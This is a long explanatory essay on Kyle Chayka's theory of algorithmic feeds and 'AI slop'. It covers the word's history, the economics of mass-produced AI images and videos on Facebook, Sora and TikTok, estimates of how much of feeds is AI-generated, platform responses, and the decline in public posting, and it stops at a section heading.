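# Kyle Chayka on AI slop and machine-generated content on social platforms

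## Chayka's theory of feeds and what he means by slop

Kyle Chayka is an American critic who writes about technology and culture for The New Yorker. He began his column there, Infinite Scroll, in 2021, and published the book *Filterworld: How Algorithms Flattened Culture* in January 2024. Several of his recent pieces, including "The Year in Slop" (December 2025), deal with "slop", the common name for low-quality digital content that people mass-produce with generative AI. He argues, roughly, that social platforms spent a decade pushing people to make generic things, and that AI tools now make them directly.

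Chayka came to the subject from art. He told Olunkwa (2024), in *Kyle Chayka*, that he studied art history at Tufts University, found a museum internship in Boston dull, worked for an art magazine in Beijing and then joined the Brooklyn art blog Hyperallergic, a job he thinks he got because he tweeted a lot. He then freelanced for years and published a book on minimalism, *The Longing for Less* (2020). In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that a piece usually starts when he begins seeing something everywhere, and that art criticism taught him to find the drama in describing it. He leaves detailed reporting on tech companies to others. *Filterworld* draws on conversations with executives, computer scientists, influencers and artists, but it is a critic's theory, and testing it requires other people's data.

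### How a feed makes things alike

A feed is the scrolling stream of posts a person sees on opening Instagram or TikTok. Most early social networks showed the newest posts first. Over the 2010s, the platforms replaced that order with software that predicts which posts will hold each user's attention and shows those first. Chayka dates the heavy use of such software to about 2015 or 2016. He told Olunkwa about a menswear influencer who used to post his coffee in the morning, knowing his followers would see it then. Under the new order, they might see it at eight in the evening.

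The software works from records of behavior, usually called engagement: who watched and for how long, and who liked, commented or scrolled past. It cannot measure whether the coffee picture is any good. In "Style Is an Algorithm", a 2018 essay for the style website Racked, excerpted in *When Algorithms Replace Tastemakers* (Chakrabarti, 2018), Chayka loosely defined algorithms as equations that "customize the delivery of content to individuals" and that change with what those individuals engage with. He described the consequence more bluntly in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World*: "There is no essential metric of quality. There is only attention."

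Chayka argues that feeds make culture more uniform because creators adapt their work to them. Fitting a feed to each person might instead have split culture into many niches, as early enthusiasts for the internet's "long tail" expected. But while anyone can publish, hardly anyone finds an audience without the feed's help, so creators watch what does well and make more of it. In a June 2026 interview, unSILOed Podcast's *The Quest for Authenticity in an Algorithm-Driven World* (2026), he said that the platform does not dictate what the content looks like. Feeds "encourage people to homogenize themselves", and writers, musicians and everyone else start to behave in similar ways "in order to game the system". They also simplify their work, since the idea in the fewest words, or the image that "lights up your brain right away", does best.

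Chayka uses everyday examples. On Twitter, posts asking people what they had for breakfast always worked well, so people kept posting them. Spotify counts a stream at thirty seconds, so musicians adjust the length of their songs. As a high-school student, Chayka discovered John Coltrane's full version of "My Favorite Things" on local radio while driving at night. According to MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024), he doubts that Spotify's software would suggest such a long track. The pressure reaches offline too. The book grew out of his 2016 essay for The Verge on what he called AirSpace, which the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Drowning in Mediocre Data* describes as the flattening of design taste into one minimalist international style.

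"Filterworld" is Chayka's name for the whole environment. The mechanism is plausible and requires only that many creators face the same ranking rule and want to do well by it. But his account doesn't establish how strong the pressure toward sameness is, or how much sameness there was before. Chayka grants part of this. He told the unSILOed Podcast that taste is "never totally organic", since a record executive in the 1990s picked the hot young band and a curator decided who went in the gallery. What struck him as new was people's fear that they had lost control of what they liked. *everything is somehow alike*, in the Sydney Review of Books, found his "utopianism about human tastemaking" strange after a decade of public anger at gatekeepers. That criticism seems fair, but it weakens his preferred alternative more than his account of feeds, because radio hosts, even those with terrible taste,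 do not automatically share one ranking rule.

### From consuming culture to producing it

Chayka was already connecting feeds with AI in the 2023 CJR interview. He said that feeds had made people conform to a standard by trial and error, whereas AI tools "tend to generate that average solution immediately", because they draw on archetypes and clichés. In his 2026 newsletter *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, which accompanied a column on AI companies' use of the language of taste, he looks back at "Style Is an Algorithm". He writes that in 2018 he argued that feeds were automating style and weakening people's own sense of what they liked, but he did not yet know that generative AI would "automate not only the consumption but the production of culture".

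The formula is a little too neat by Chayka's own account. He argues in *Filterworld* that people already made culture to fit the feeds, so feeds were shaping production through people all along. But someone had to notice that breakfast tweets worked and write them, and would eventually get bored. A person with an image generator can skip most of that slow process and produce far more than anyone would make by hand.

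Some of the most popular AI videos are also not "average" in any ordinary sense. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) opens with a one-minute melodrama, viewed 186.5 million times, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a wealthy white cat. The video is neither dull nor inoffensive. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists surrealism as one of the main ways in which slop varies. Chayka's description suits a machine-made logo or page of prose better than it suits the cat videos. It still partly applies to them, because the Reddit users whom Li and Banks studied constantly complained about seeing the same cat hero and the same plot with small changes. Imitation under a ranking rule would produce clips that are bizarre but alike, so here the part of Chayka's theory about feeds explains more than the part about AI.

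### A short history of the word

In the 1700s "slop" meant soft mud, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). In the 1800s it came to mean food waste fed to pigs, and then rubbish in general. People online used it as an insult before it had anything to do with AI. Li and Banks searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan and found the earliest use in February 2010. Through the 2010s, forum users applied the word to films and other culture they thought lazy and homogenized. They began using it for machine-made pictures once image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared.

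The software developer Simon Willison did much to establish the AI sense of "slop". In his blog post *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (May 8, 2024), he took up a remark by a poster called deepfates, who had seen "slop" becoming a term of art as "spam" once did for email. Willison liked the parallel because it doesn't condemn the technology itself, since plenty of AI output is not slop, just as plenty of promotional material is not spam. He used the word for content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. He has since shortened the definition to content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

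Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop" in June 2025. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year that November, and Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its own in December, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually mass-produced with AI.

Willison's definition of slop concerns conduct, specifically passing on material to someone else that nobody has checked, while Merriam-Webster's concerns the quality of the material. A fluent report that a colleague generated and never read is slop by Willison's definition even if it turns out to be decent. An ugly AI picture that somebody chose with care is probably slop only by Merriam-Webster's. Willison does not always apply his own test. In April 2025 he called it "grade A slop" when University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, although he noted that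 the researchers had reviewed each comment first.

"Unrequested" is also hard to define on an algorithmic feed. The software treats a like or a share as a sign that the user wants more, so someone who lingered over one cat video has, in effect, asked for the next. Some of the Reddit users in Li and Banks had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still got cat videos, and they would not agree that they had asked for them.

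### Everlane, and slop without AI

Chayka uses "slop" for more than A.I. output. Michigan Public's *Shein buys Everlane, which sold millennials the dream of ethical, affordable luxury* (2026) reported that Shein, the fast-fashion giant known for dresses under fifteen dollars, bought Everlane, a clothing company that sold minimalist basics, in May 2026. In a column that followed the takeover, which he excerpts in his newsletter *RIP Millennial lifestyle brands* (2026), Chayka calls slop the coming "central metaphor" for the culture of the late 2020s. "A.I. produces slop," he writes, "but so do vampiric private-equity investors and rapacious billionaires". They do it by merging companies and making hollow licensing deals, in which the owner of a brand rents out the name.

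Chayka describes a broken promise. Brands like Everlane told customers that digital technology would cut out the layers between maker and buyer, and that the savings would go into better goods. Chayka does not think the results were ever artisanal, but they at least offered hope that mass-made goods could be decent. He argues that the pretense is now gone, and his example is Blank Street, a venture-funded coffee chain with an Everlane-like color scheme, which offers "neither taste nor provenance, only speed, price, and availability".

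Other writers also use the word broadly. *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026), a Making Science Public blog post that collects slop words, quotes the journalist Max Read tentatively defining slop as something close to "fully optimized to the point of texturelessness", which would make crossover SUVs "carslop". In *Slop as a way of life*, Austin (2025) calls an R.E.M. song he heard in an empty grocery store slop, because nobody had chosen it and it was there only to prevent silence. He adds that real people still make most of the slop we see, often without AI. In one respect these writers are returning to the 4chan sense, in which slop was something film studios made.

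Chayka's broad use of "slop" makes sense. An AI cat video and a licensed brand name both widely circulate a poor imitation of something people once valued, and in both cases the maker gains more from volume than from care. The broad use also covers the recycled junk that filled feeds in 2019, before ChatGPT. In Chayka's view, AI speeds up a process that was already under way.

Blank Street has to rent shops, buy beans and pay staff, so each extra cup costs something, whereas Kommers and colleagues describe the cost of AI content as near zero. They argue that this makes it worthwhile to serve tastes that producers used to ignore because too few people shared them to cover the cost. Someone could make a video for an audience of one, perhaps of a relative dancing or of themselves walking on the moon. On that account, cheap production should bring more variety, where Chayka expects less. Both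 could be true if people make odd videos for private viewing while feeds show similar material to millions, but the coffee-shop comparison doesn't show which effect is larger.

The comparison with Blank Street also leaves out origin. Blank Street's customers know whose coffee they are drinking, but people often do not know when they are looking at AI material, and some of them act on it. One Reddit user in Li and Banks described parents who gave up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated ads. Other users rejected pictures solely because no person had made them. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a Columbia University report, describes a further problem that private equity does not cause. Platform moderators now face large amounts of easily produced, ambiguous material that is hard to classify and hard to justify removing.

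### Is the word any use?

The computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro would like to drop the term "AI slop". Belshaw, in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, quotes him at length and agrees. Horta Ribeiro objects to the definition in Kommers and colleagues, which gives three typical features of slop: it looks competent but lacks substance, it takes far less effort than making the same thing without AI, and it is easy to mass-produce. He replies that the first two depend on the period. Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions also made it easy to produce things that look good, yet nobody calls an edited phone clip slop. By the standards of an earlier time, all of TikTok would qualify. Platforms were also already full of mass-produced videos in which a mechanical voice reads out a Reddit story over footage of somebody playing a phone game. He thinks the label "collapses too many different phenomena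 into a single sneer" and credits the technology with too much independent power, as talk of "the algorithm" did before it.

The point about dates is weaker than it looks. "Cheap" is relative to a date as well and remains a useful word, and a sudden drop in effort is exactly what one would want a name for. Kommers and colleagues say openly that slop has no sharp boundary and offer only a family resemblance. Li and Banks reach a similar place from the users' side. They coded 516 Reddit posts and comments and concluded that slop is a "fuzzy set" whose edges people argue over, with some users defending clips they enjoyed as not really slop. (They collected only posts containing the phrase "AI slop", so their study cannot show whether ordinary people would also apply the word to a coffee chain.)

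The complaint about collapsing is harder to answer. Chayka doesn't pin everything on AI, and in the Everlane column he spreads the blame very widely. But that breadth makes the collapsing worse, because a word that covers image generators, brand licensing and flat whites no longer identifies a cause. The comparison with "the algorithm" also applies to him, though less. When he explains himself at length, as in the June 2026 interview, he talks about incentives and how people respond to them, which is what Horta Ribeiro says the word should have meant.

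Mantzarlis (2025), in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, loves the term but fears it will become too broad. "Fake news" once meant invented headlines that people posted on Facebook for profit, until politicians made it a catchall, and he expects the same to happen to "AI slop" unless people divide it into categories. He sorts it by purpose and by form, and observes that most of it is not misinformation, because it does not pretend to be genuine. These categories help, but they don't settle how to judge quality. To measure slop, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, first had to ask 19 writers, linguists, philosophers and other specialists what they meant by the word, and they concede that human writing can read as slop too. Counting AI-made posts is therefore easier than counting slop, and the two counts could differ a good deal.

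## How AI-generated images and video fill the feeds

Chayka's main explanation for slop is that people make what the feed rewards with attention, but many of them also want money. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, an investigation by the independent news site 404 Media, opens with a YouTube lesson by Gyan Abhishek, an Indian instructor. On a giant touch screen, he flicks through AI-generated pictures on Facebook and stops at a skeletal old man covered in hundreds of bugs. He explains in Hindi that pages that post pictures like this collect likes, and that Facebook pays for the likes. He then offers to show viewers how to make the pictures.

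### Why volume pays

The maker types a request into an image or video generator and posts many variants of the result. The feed promotes the few that hold people's attention, and the platform pays for the views or likes. Other makers then copy whatever did well. For the maker, the sum is simple:

profit per clip = payout rate × expected views − cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform pays 20 cents per thousand views and an AI clip costs ten cents to generate. One AI clip in a hundred gets a million views, and the other 99 get 200 each. A careful human spends $50 on each clip and has a hit ten times as often.

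| Invented example | AI clip | Handmade clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.10 | $50.00 |
| Chance of a million views | 1 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Expected views | 10,198 | 100,180 |
| Expected payout | $2.04 | $20.04 |
| Expected profit | $1.94 | −$29.96 |

Ninety-nine of every hundred AI clips lose six cents each, but the hundredth earns enough to leave the maker well ahead. Taking more care with each clip is a bad investment. Spending five dollars more per clip would pay only if it raised the share of hits from 1% to about 3.5%, and the same five dollars would buy fifty more clips. Competition doesn't quickly end these profits either. If copycats reduced everyone's chance of a hit, AI clips would keep making money until that chance fell to about 1 in 3,300.

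Real costs vary, and the sum ignores the maker's time. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mentions a network of more than 200 web domains whose operators used language models to produce clickbait for as little as $2.25 an article. The money also doesn't have to come from the platform. A story in 404 Media's collection *AI Slop* (July 2026) describes how a company called Rosabella used AI content to sell supplements on TikTok Shop. It quotes advice that anyone selling health products to a 50-year-old should make the avatar 50 years old.

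### Shrimp Jesus

In 2024, AI-generated pictures of Jesus merged with shrimp spread across Facebook. Gizmodo lists some of the other images that appeared alongside them, including a homeless veteran with a badly worded sign and police officers carrying massive Bibles. "Shrimp Jesus" became the nickname for the whole genre.

Jason Koebler of 404 Media traced where such pictures came from. According to Willison's (2024) blog post about the investigation, *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, the makers were mostly individuals in countries like India and the Philippines who had learned from get-rich-quick YouTubers how to game Facebook's Creator Bonus Program. Gizmodo adds Pakistan, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia to the list. They used standalone tools such as Microsoft's AI Image Creator and posted dozens of images a day, sometimes every hour, across as many accounts as they could. Posting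 steadily could get an account invited into the bonus program, so posting in volume helped makers qualify for payment as well as produce a popular image.

Abhishek tells his students that Indians are "very emotional" and will like and share pictures of suffering. He also shows them a page called Dream Home, which has 113,000 followers and posts houses shaped like roosters and hummingbirds. He says its traffic comes mainly from the United States and that American views earn more. His figures deserve some suspicion, since he is trying to attract an audience. He says Facebook pays $100 per thousand likes and that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100, but at that rate it would have earned $70.

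His advice about the houses is, "The more unique the thing you show the audience, the more engagement." But the houses, like the cat videos, are bizarre and still similar to one another, and a viewer who has seen the rooster house can probably imagine the giraffe one.

Facebook's owner, Meta, told Sherwood News that it encouraged creators to use AI "to produce high-quality content" within its rules. A month earlier, Sherwood had found a similar practice on Twitter, where people in Vietnam programmed bots to collect likes and a share of the site's revenue.

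### Sora and Vibes

The Shrimp Jesus makers put AI pictures into a feed built for people's own posts. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds that contained only AI video. Meta opened Vibes inside its Meta AI app late in the month, and OpenAI followed on September 30 with Sora, an invitation-only iPhone app for the United States and Canada. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* that both feeds recommended new videos based on what a person had already engaged with.

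Sora's novelty was a feature that OpenAI first called cameos and later characters. A new user read numbers aloud to the camera and turned their head as instructed, and the app built a digital copy of their face and voice. They could then put the copy into any scene they described, and could let friends do the same. The reviewer in Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* generated clips of himself walking a bulldog through San Francisco and fighting in the original Mortal Kombat. Each ten-second clip took a few minutes to generate. He found the likeness surprisingly good, but the voice sounded like him only occasionally. Downloaded clips carried a visible watermark, and Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) notes that OpenAI also embedded digital credentials in them.

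OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), listed "RL-sloptimized feeds" among the company's concerns. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for results, so a feed rewarded for viewing time will learn to show whatever keeps people watching. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same danger in *Sora 2*. He promised that if most users did not feel after six months that Sora had improved their lives, OpenAI would change it, and would close it if the changes failed.

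OpenAI said it was not optimizing the Sora feed for time spent. By default, the feed favored people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make one, and users could tell it in ordinary language what they wanted to see. But OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and follower counts among the possible signals, much as on any other platform, plus the user's ChatGPT history unless they switched that off. Outsiders could not see how the software weighed a view against a remix.

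Sora users also weren't making clips for a Facebook-style bonus. At launch, OpenAI's only plan for making money was to charge users for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. The feed still filled with junk. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes Pikachu robbing a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler, both seen within moments of opening the app. Payouts explain much of the junk on Facebook in 2024, but people evidently also make it for fun.

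Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, came to think that Sora's appeal lay in the fun of making videos. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he admits that he first preferred Vibes, which he found calming, and thought Sora was a "parlor trick". He had relied on an old rule of thumb that 90% of users only consume, 9% edit or share things and 1% create. Then Sora proved far more popular than Vibes, and its fans told him they lost hours to making clips. He began to wonder whether the rule described human nature or only how hard it had been to make things.

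Thompson places this in a longer history. Writing let an idea travel without its author, printing made copies cheap, and the internet made distribution free. Turning an idea into a finished work was still hard, and AI now does that. He expects a lot of the results to be terrible. But he argues that professionals who complain about lost craft already have a creative outlet, and most people have never had one. He also likes a feed that is openly all AI, because nobody has to keep checking what is real.

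Some evidence supports Thompson. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* summarizes a podcast in which the Sora team said that nearly all users made something on their first day and 70% did when they came back. Those are the company's own figures, and the second leaves out everyone who never came back. Still, they make it hard to accept Cal Newport's claim, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, that the app took TikTok and removed "any last vestiges of human agency", since someone had to want to see a clip like the bulldog one for it to be made. Thompson's defense works best for a joke among friends, who know the face in the clip and whose idea it was. It is weaker for a stranger who sees the same clip on Facebook, where 404 Media found Sora videos of immigration raids going viral.

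Newport's other worry, the cost of running the app, has held up better. Sora passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, but by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the US. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites Wall Street Journal findings that users peaked at about a million and soon fell to around 500,000, while the app cost roughly a million dollars a day. At the lower user count, OpenAI paid about two dollars per user per day, which let people make clips nearly for free.

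On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and competition from Anthropic and Google. The Decoder adds that people inside the company feared the low-quality clips would damage its brand. Alcolea's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* (2026) notes that a billion-dollar deal with Disney also fell through. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the date when other companies' software would lose access to the model. In July, Altman said that he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora. The headline of Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) gives the same reason for Sora's closure, but the article cites computing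 costs.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa, according to a Chinese summary, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (凤凰网, 2026). The startup would adapt the model and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model itself. The deal would not bring back the consumer app, but the supply of AI video hardly depends on that app, since Alcolea writes that other video generators, led by Chinese ones, have boomed since Sora closed.

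### Fruit Love Island

In March 2026, as OpenAI was giving up on Sora, TikTok users were watching Fruit Love Island, a series of short AI-generated episodes in which fruits kiss, date, fight and make up. Chayka discussed it with the journalist Taylor Lorenz on her podcast, Power User. In her notes for the episode, *AI Fruit Slop Is The New Greek Mythology w/ Kyle Chayka*, Lorenz credits the show with millions of viewers and lists its imitators, including The Summer I Turned Fruity, The Fruitpire Diaries and Fruit Paternity Court. Makers have ChatGPT write the scripts, and they turn out hits "in minutes". Lorenz calls the business "attention arbitrage", which roughly means getting attention cheaply and selling it for more. Brands such as Olipop and Slim Jim appeared in the comments.

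In the notes, written to promote an episode, Lorenz also claims that the stories often slide into misogyny and violence, with fruit women berated and fruit babies thrown to their deaths, and that they keep viewers in a state of stress. The plots are easy to check by watching the videos. For the stress claim, she mentions dopamine and cortisol but cites no study. The notes include no quotes from Chayka.

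The imitators' titles are the kind of cliché Chayka expects from AI tools, but people chose them, presumably because viewers recognize a famous title at once. The fruit dramas seem to be made by rapid trial and error, whereas Chayka thinks AI lets creators skip that process. A creator who can test a dozen plots in an afternoon will soon learn whether cruelty holds viewers, without having planned to make something cruel.

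### How much of the feed is AI?

Famous cases are a poor guide to what appears in an ordinary feed, and the best-known estimates come from companies with a commercial interest. Pangram, which sells software that detects AI writing, released a browser extension in April 2026 that checks posts as people scroll. In July it published results from users who had agreed to share them. It classified 13.8% of 1,002,627 posts on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit as AI-generated. Among LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words, the share was 41%, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

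The method has the advantage of counting posts that someone saw. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* makes this point, and also discloses that Pangram used to advertise on 404 Media. Pangram says its false alarm rate is about one in 10,000. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, false alarms would account for only about one percentage point of the 13.8 percent.

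Who took part matters more. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, calls the figure a "lower bound" because people who install a detector probably avoid AI posts. But people may also install one because their feeds are full of AI posts. The 404 Media reporter tried the extension after writing about how such posts were wearing him out. The average also depends heavily on LinkedIn, which supplied a third of the posts and 62% of the flagged ones. Without LinkedIn, the rate falls to roughly 8%. On Reddit, people wrote 98.1% of the replies, but 11.6% of the posts that started discussions were AI-generated.

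Pangram counted all AI text, whether or not it was slop. It excluded posts under 50 words and all of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, so its figures don't cover Shrimp Jesus or the AI-generated fruit. People who write long LinkedIn posts have different aims, mostly a reputation or customers, but text that takes little effort to produce makes those easier to pursue too.

The usual figure for video comes from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools. In November 2025 it estimated that AI-generated videos made up more than 20% of what YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, showed new users. PPC Land gives the figure as 21% and calls all of it slop, with a further 33% of "brainrot". *YouTube的AI生死局*, a Chinese translation of a Forbes article published by 虎嗅网 (2026), describes the same videos only as AI-generated. YouTube dismissed the report as isolated and unverified, and said that new accounts see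 an unusually wide mix while the software learns their interests. Forbes then watched 200 Shorts on a long-established account and judged 35 of them (17.5%) AI-generated. That is only one account, but the result makes YouTube's explanation less convincing. Outside social media, Fortune (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier.

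### What the platforms are doing about it

By 2026 some platforms were turning against AI content while others embraced it, according to Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop*. LinkedIn has done both. For years it offered an AI writing tool in its post composer. In May 2026 it said it would discourage AI content, and 404 Media reported that it had removed the tool from the post button, though PPC Land says LinkedIn merely renamed it "Enhance post". Pangram's detector flagged an executive's announcement of the crackdown as AI-written. On July 30 LinkedIn introduced a button labeled "Seems like AI slop", and Fortune reported that a million people had clicked it within a month. The clicks show that users are annoyed, but they are weaker evidence of which posts were AI-generated, since people are guessing.

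Reddit deletes AI posts, bans spammers and advertises itself with the slogan "people are best". YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Forbes that nobody wants a screen full of slop, but that he also wants good ideas made with AI to come through. In April, shortly after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, YouTube gave Shorts users a tool for making digital avatars of themselves, much like Sora's. A former YouTube executive told Forbes that viewers will solve the problem by watching something else, because the software will then stop recommending the bad videos. That would require people to avoid bad videos, but millions watched Fruit Love Island.

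These measures affect different parts of the maker's profit calculation. A new avatar tool lowers the cost of a clip, while demoting AI posts reduces its expected views. In the invented example, a filter that stopped nine out of ten AI hits would still leave the maker a profit of 14 cents a clip. If the platform refused to pay for AI clips, the maker would lose money on every one. But this only works on platforms that pay makers, and they would still have to identify which clips are AI.

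## What the flood does to posting and taste

In July 2025 Chayka published a column, "Are You Experiencing Posting Ennui?", about users who once shared bits of their lives online and no longer feel like it. He suggested that social media might be heading toward "Posting Zero", the point at which ordinary people stop sharing things. ThePrint's *What is 'Posting Zero'?* explains the name as a play on "Google Zero", a hypothetical internet in which search engines no longer send anyone to websites.

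### Posting Zero

Chayka remembers feeds full of friends' breakfasts and pets. In a passage the host read aloud in WNYC's *How Your Social Media Feeds and Habits Have Changed*, he describes feeds now filled with influencers aspiring to "high-budget polish", war headlines, AI-generated images and text, and trolling, where a sandwich photo looks out of place. According to WNYC, some of the people he spoke to were wary of oversharing, and younger ones felt they had to curate their posts to a formula to fit in beside the professionals.

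Ordinary posts also get less attention. Embedded's earlier essay *We're all lurkers now* gives the clearest explanation, which doesn't depend on AI. Once apps prioritized discovering strangers, everyone was broadcasting and fewer people were around to like or reply, so people felt less inclined to share.

Each departure makes the feed duller for those who stay. Chayka writes that "the presence of normies was what made social media worth tuning into", and he compares what they will leave behind to litter on a once busy beach: corporate marketing, slop and the posts of "thirsty hustlers". In his account, slop helps drive people away and is also part of what remains after they leave. The evidence that it remains is much better than the evidence that it drives people away.

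In interviews, Chayka has emphasized commerce more than AI. PhilSTAR Life's *'Posting Zero' era* quotes him telling the BBC's Katty Kay that social media "has become less social" and is now more about "highly commodified content". RNZ's *Posting ennui* (2025), in its summary of a radio conversation with him, mentions influencers filling the feeds, but also people reclaiming some privacy. Wanting privacy would be a reason to stop posting even in a feed full of friends.

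WNYC's listeners gave mixed accounts. A 35-year-old named Joseph had deleted all his accounts three or four years earlier, partly because of "dead internet theory", the belief that bots produce much of what people see online. He must have left around or before ChatGPT's release, so some people were already leaving because they suspected fakery before the flood. A 24-year-old reported now putting casual pictures in Stories, which vanish after a day, and keeping permanent posts formal. Shelley in Greenpoint was happy on Facebook, where somebody had just offered to digitize a record for her for free.

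### What Meta's figures show

The most detailed numbers come from an antitrust case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused Meta of monopolizing a market for apps that connect friends and family. Meta replied that people now use Facebook and Instagram much as they use TikTok. That defense gave Meta a strong incentive to show how little friends' posts matter. The judge accepted Meta's argument and ruled in its favor.

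In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Over two years, those shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram, which implies starting points of about 22% and 11%. Meanwhile, the share of time spent on Reels, short videos from strangers, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

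These figures measure viewing, and a share can fall without anyone posting less. Suppose someone spends 50 minutes a day on Facebook, 11 of them, or 22%, on friends' posts. If they add 15 minutes of Reels, the share drops to 17%, although they spend as long on friends' posts as before. But the court also found, from Meta's internal documents and testimony, that users had become far less likely to post publicly and mostly shared things in private messages. By Meta's own count, Social Media Today reports, people send 63 times as many messages in its apps each day as they publish public posts.

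The court gave six causes:

- Smartphones spread, from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and made group chats easy.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- Recommendation software got much better at finding videos that a given person would like.
- Friend lists went stale, and filled up with people from long-ago summer camps.
- TikTok arrived in 2018 and Meta copied it.
- Social norms turned against public posting.

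The AI in this list chooses videos. The court does not blame software that makes them.

The opinion also reverses part of Chayka's sequence. As people posted less, Meta had fewer friends' posts to show and filled the gap with strangers' videos. According to one internal document, Instagram was "running out of" friends-and-family "inventory". The psychologist Constance de Saint Laurent makes a similar argument in RTÉ's *Why have so many people stopped posting on social media?*. She dates the decline to about 2018 or 2019 and thinks it began with privacy, when people realized that they could no longer post private pictures and "be fine with it". Platforms saw that users were still watching and gave them something else to watch. She calls this a "double movement", which seems the most sensible reading. The drop in posting and the shift to strangers' videos reinforced each other, and it is hard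 to tell from Meta's figures which had the larger effect.

### A decline older than the flood

Even de Saint Laurent's date is probably too late. In April 2016 The Information reported, from confidential company data, that Facebook users were sharing less about their own lives and that the company had set up a team in London to reverse the trend. Engadget's *Facebook isn't so much about status updates anymore* (2016) reports that between mid-2014 and mid-2015 all sharing fell by 5.5% but personal updates fell by 21%, and that personal updates were still falling in 2016.

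Griffith (2016), in *Facebook Users Are Sharing Fewer Personal Updates and It's a Big Problem*, explained this much as Chayka does, years before convincing image generators existed. Professional videos and articles had made inside jokes, blurry photos and half-baked opinions feel out of place, and a site that once felt like a conversation among friends had become public. She warned that without personal updates Facebook would be a "glorified, $327 billion content recommendation engine".

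Surveys fit the same timeline. Morning Consult's *People Have Become Pickier About What They Post to Social Media* found that 28% of US social media users, and 37% of Gen Z adults, were posting less on their favorite platform than a year before. Of those who had cut back, 27% mentioned their mental health. News reports on Posting Zero in 2025 cited what appears to be this poll as recent, but The Star's *People are becoming more picky about what they post on social media* covered it in October 2023, before most of the AI flood.

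A later British survey, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), found that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its method between the surveys and calls the trend only indicative. Its senior research manager linked the fall to short video, according to Global Dating Insights' *UK Social Media Users Shift From Social Platforms To Video Apps*. Ofcom also found that the share of people worried that old posts would cause them trouble rose from 43% to 49% in a year.

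Briefly's *Gen Z pulling back from social media, except TikTok, survey finds* summarizes a survey that covered both halves of Chayka's claim. In March 2026, 34% of Gen Z respondents said they rarely posted or engaged, and 39% had noticed more low-quality AI content. But people can notice slop without leaving because of it. A platform could test the connection quite easily by hiding AI posts from a random group of users and seeing whether they posted more than everyone else.

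AI-generated content can't explain a decline in posting that was under way in 2015. It may well have sped up the decline since then, but it is at most one of several causes. "Zero" also looks a long way off when about half of British users still take part in some form. People who have moved to group chats still share their breakfasts, so the loss to their friends may be small. But the public side of social media shrinks, and Chayka valued it as a real-time record made by anyone who was experiencing anything. The researcher danah boyd (2026), in *Where Has Social Media Gone?*, observes that her students have never known social media without recommended content. If people like them never started posting, surveys that ask who has cut back will miss them.

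### Taste-washing and tasteslop

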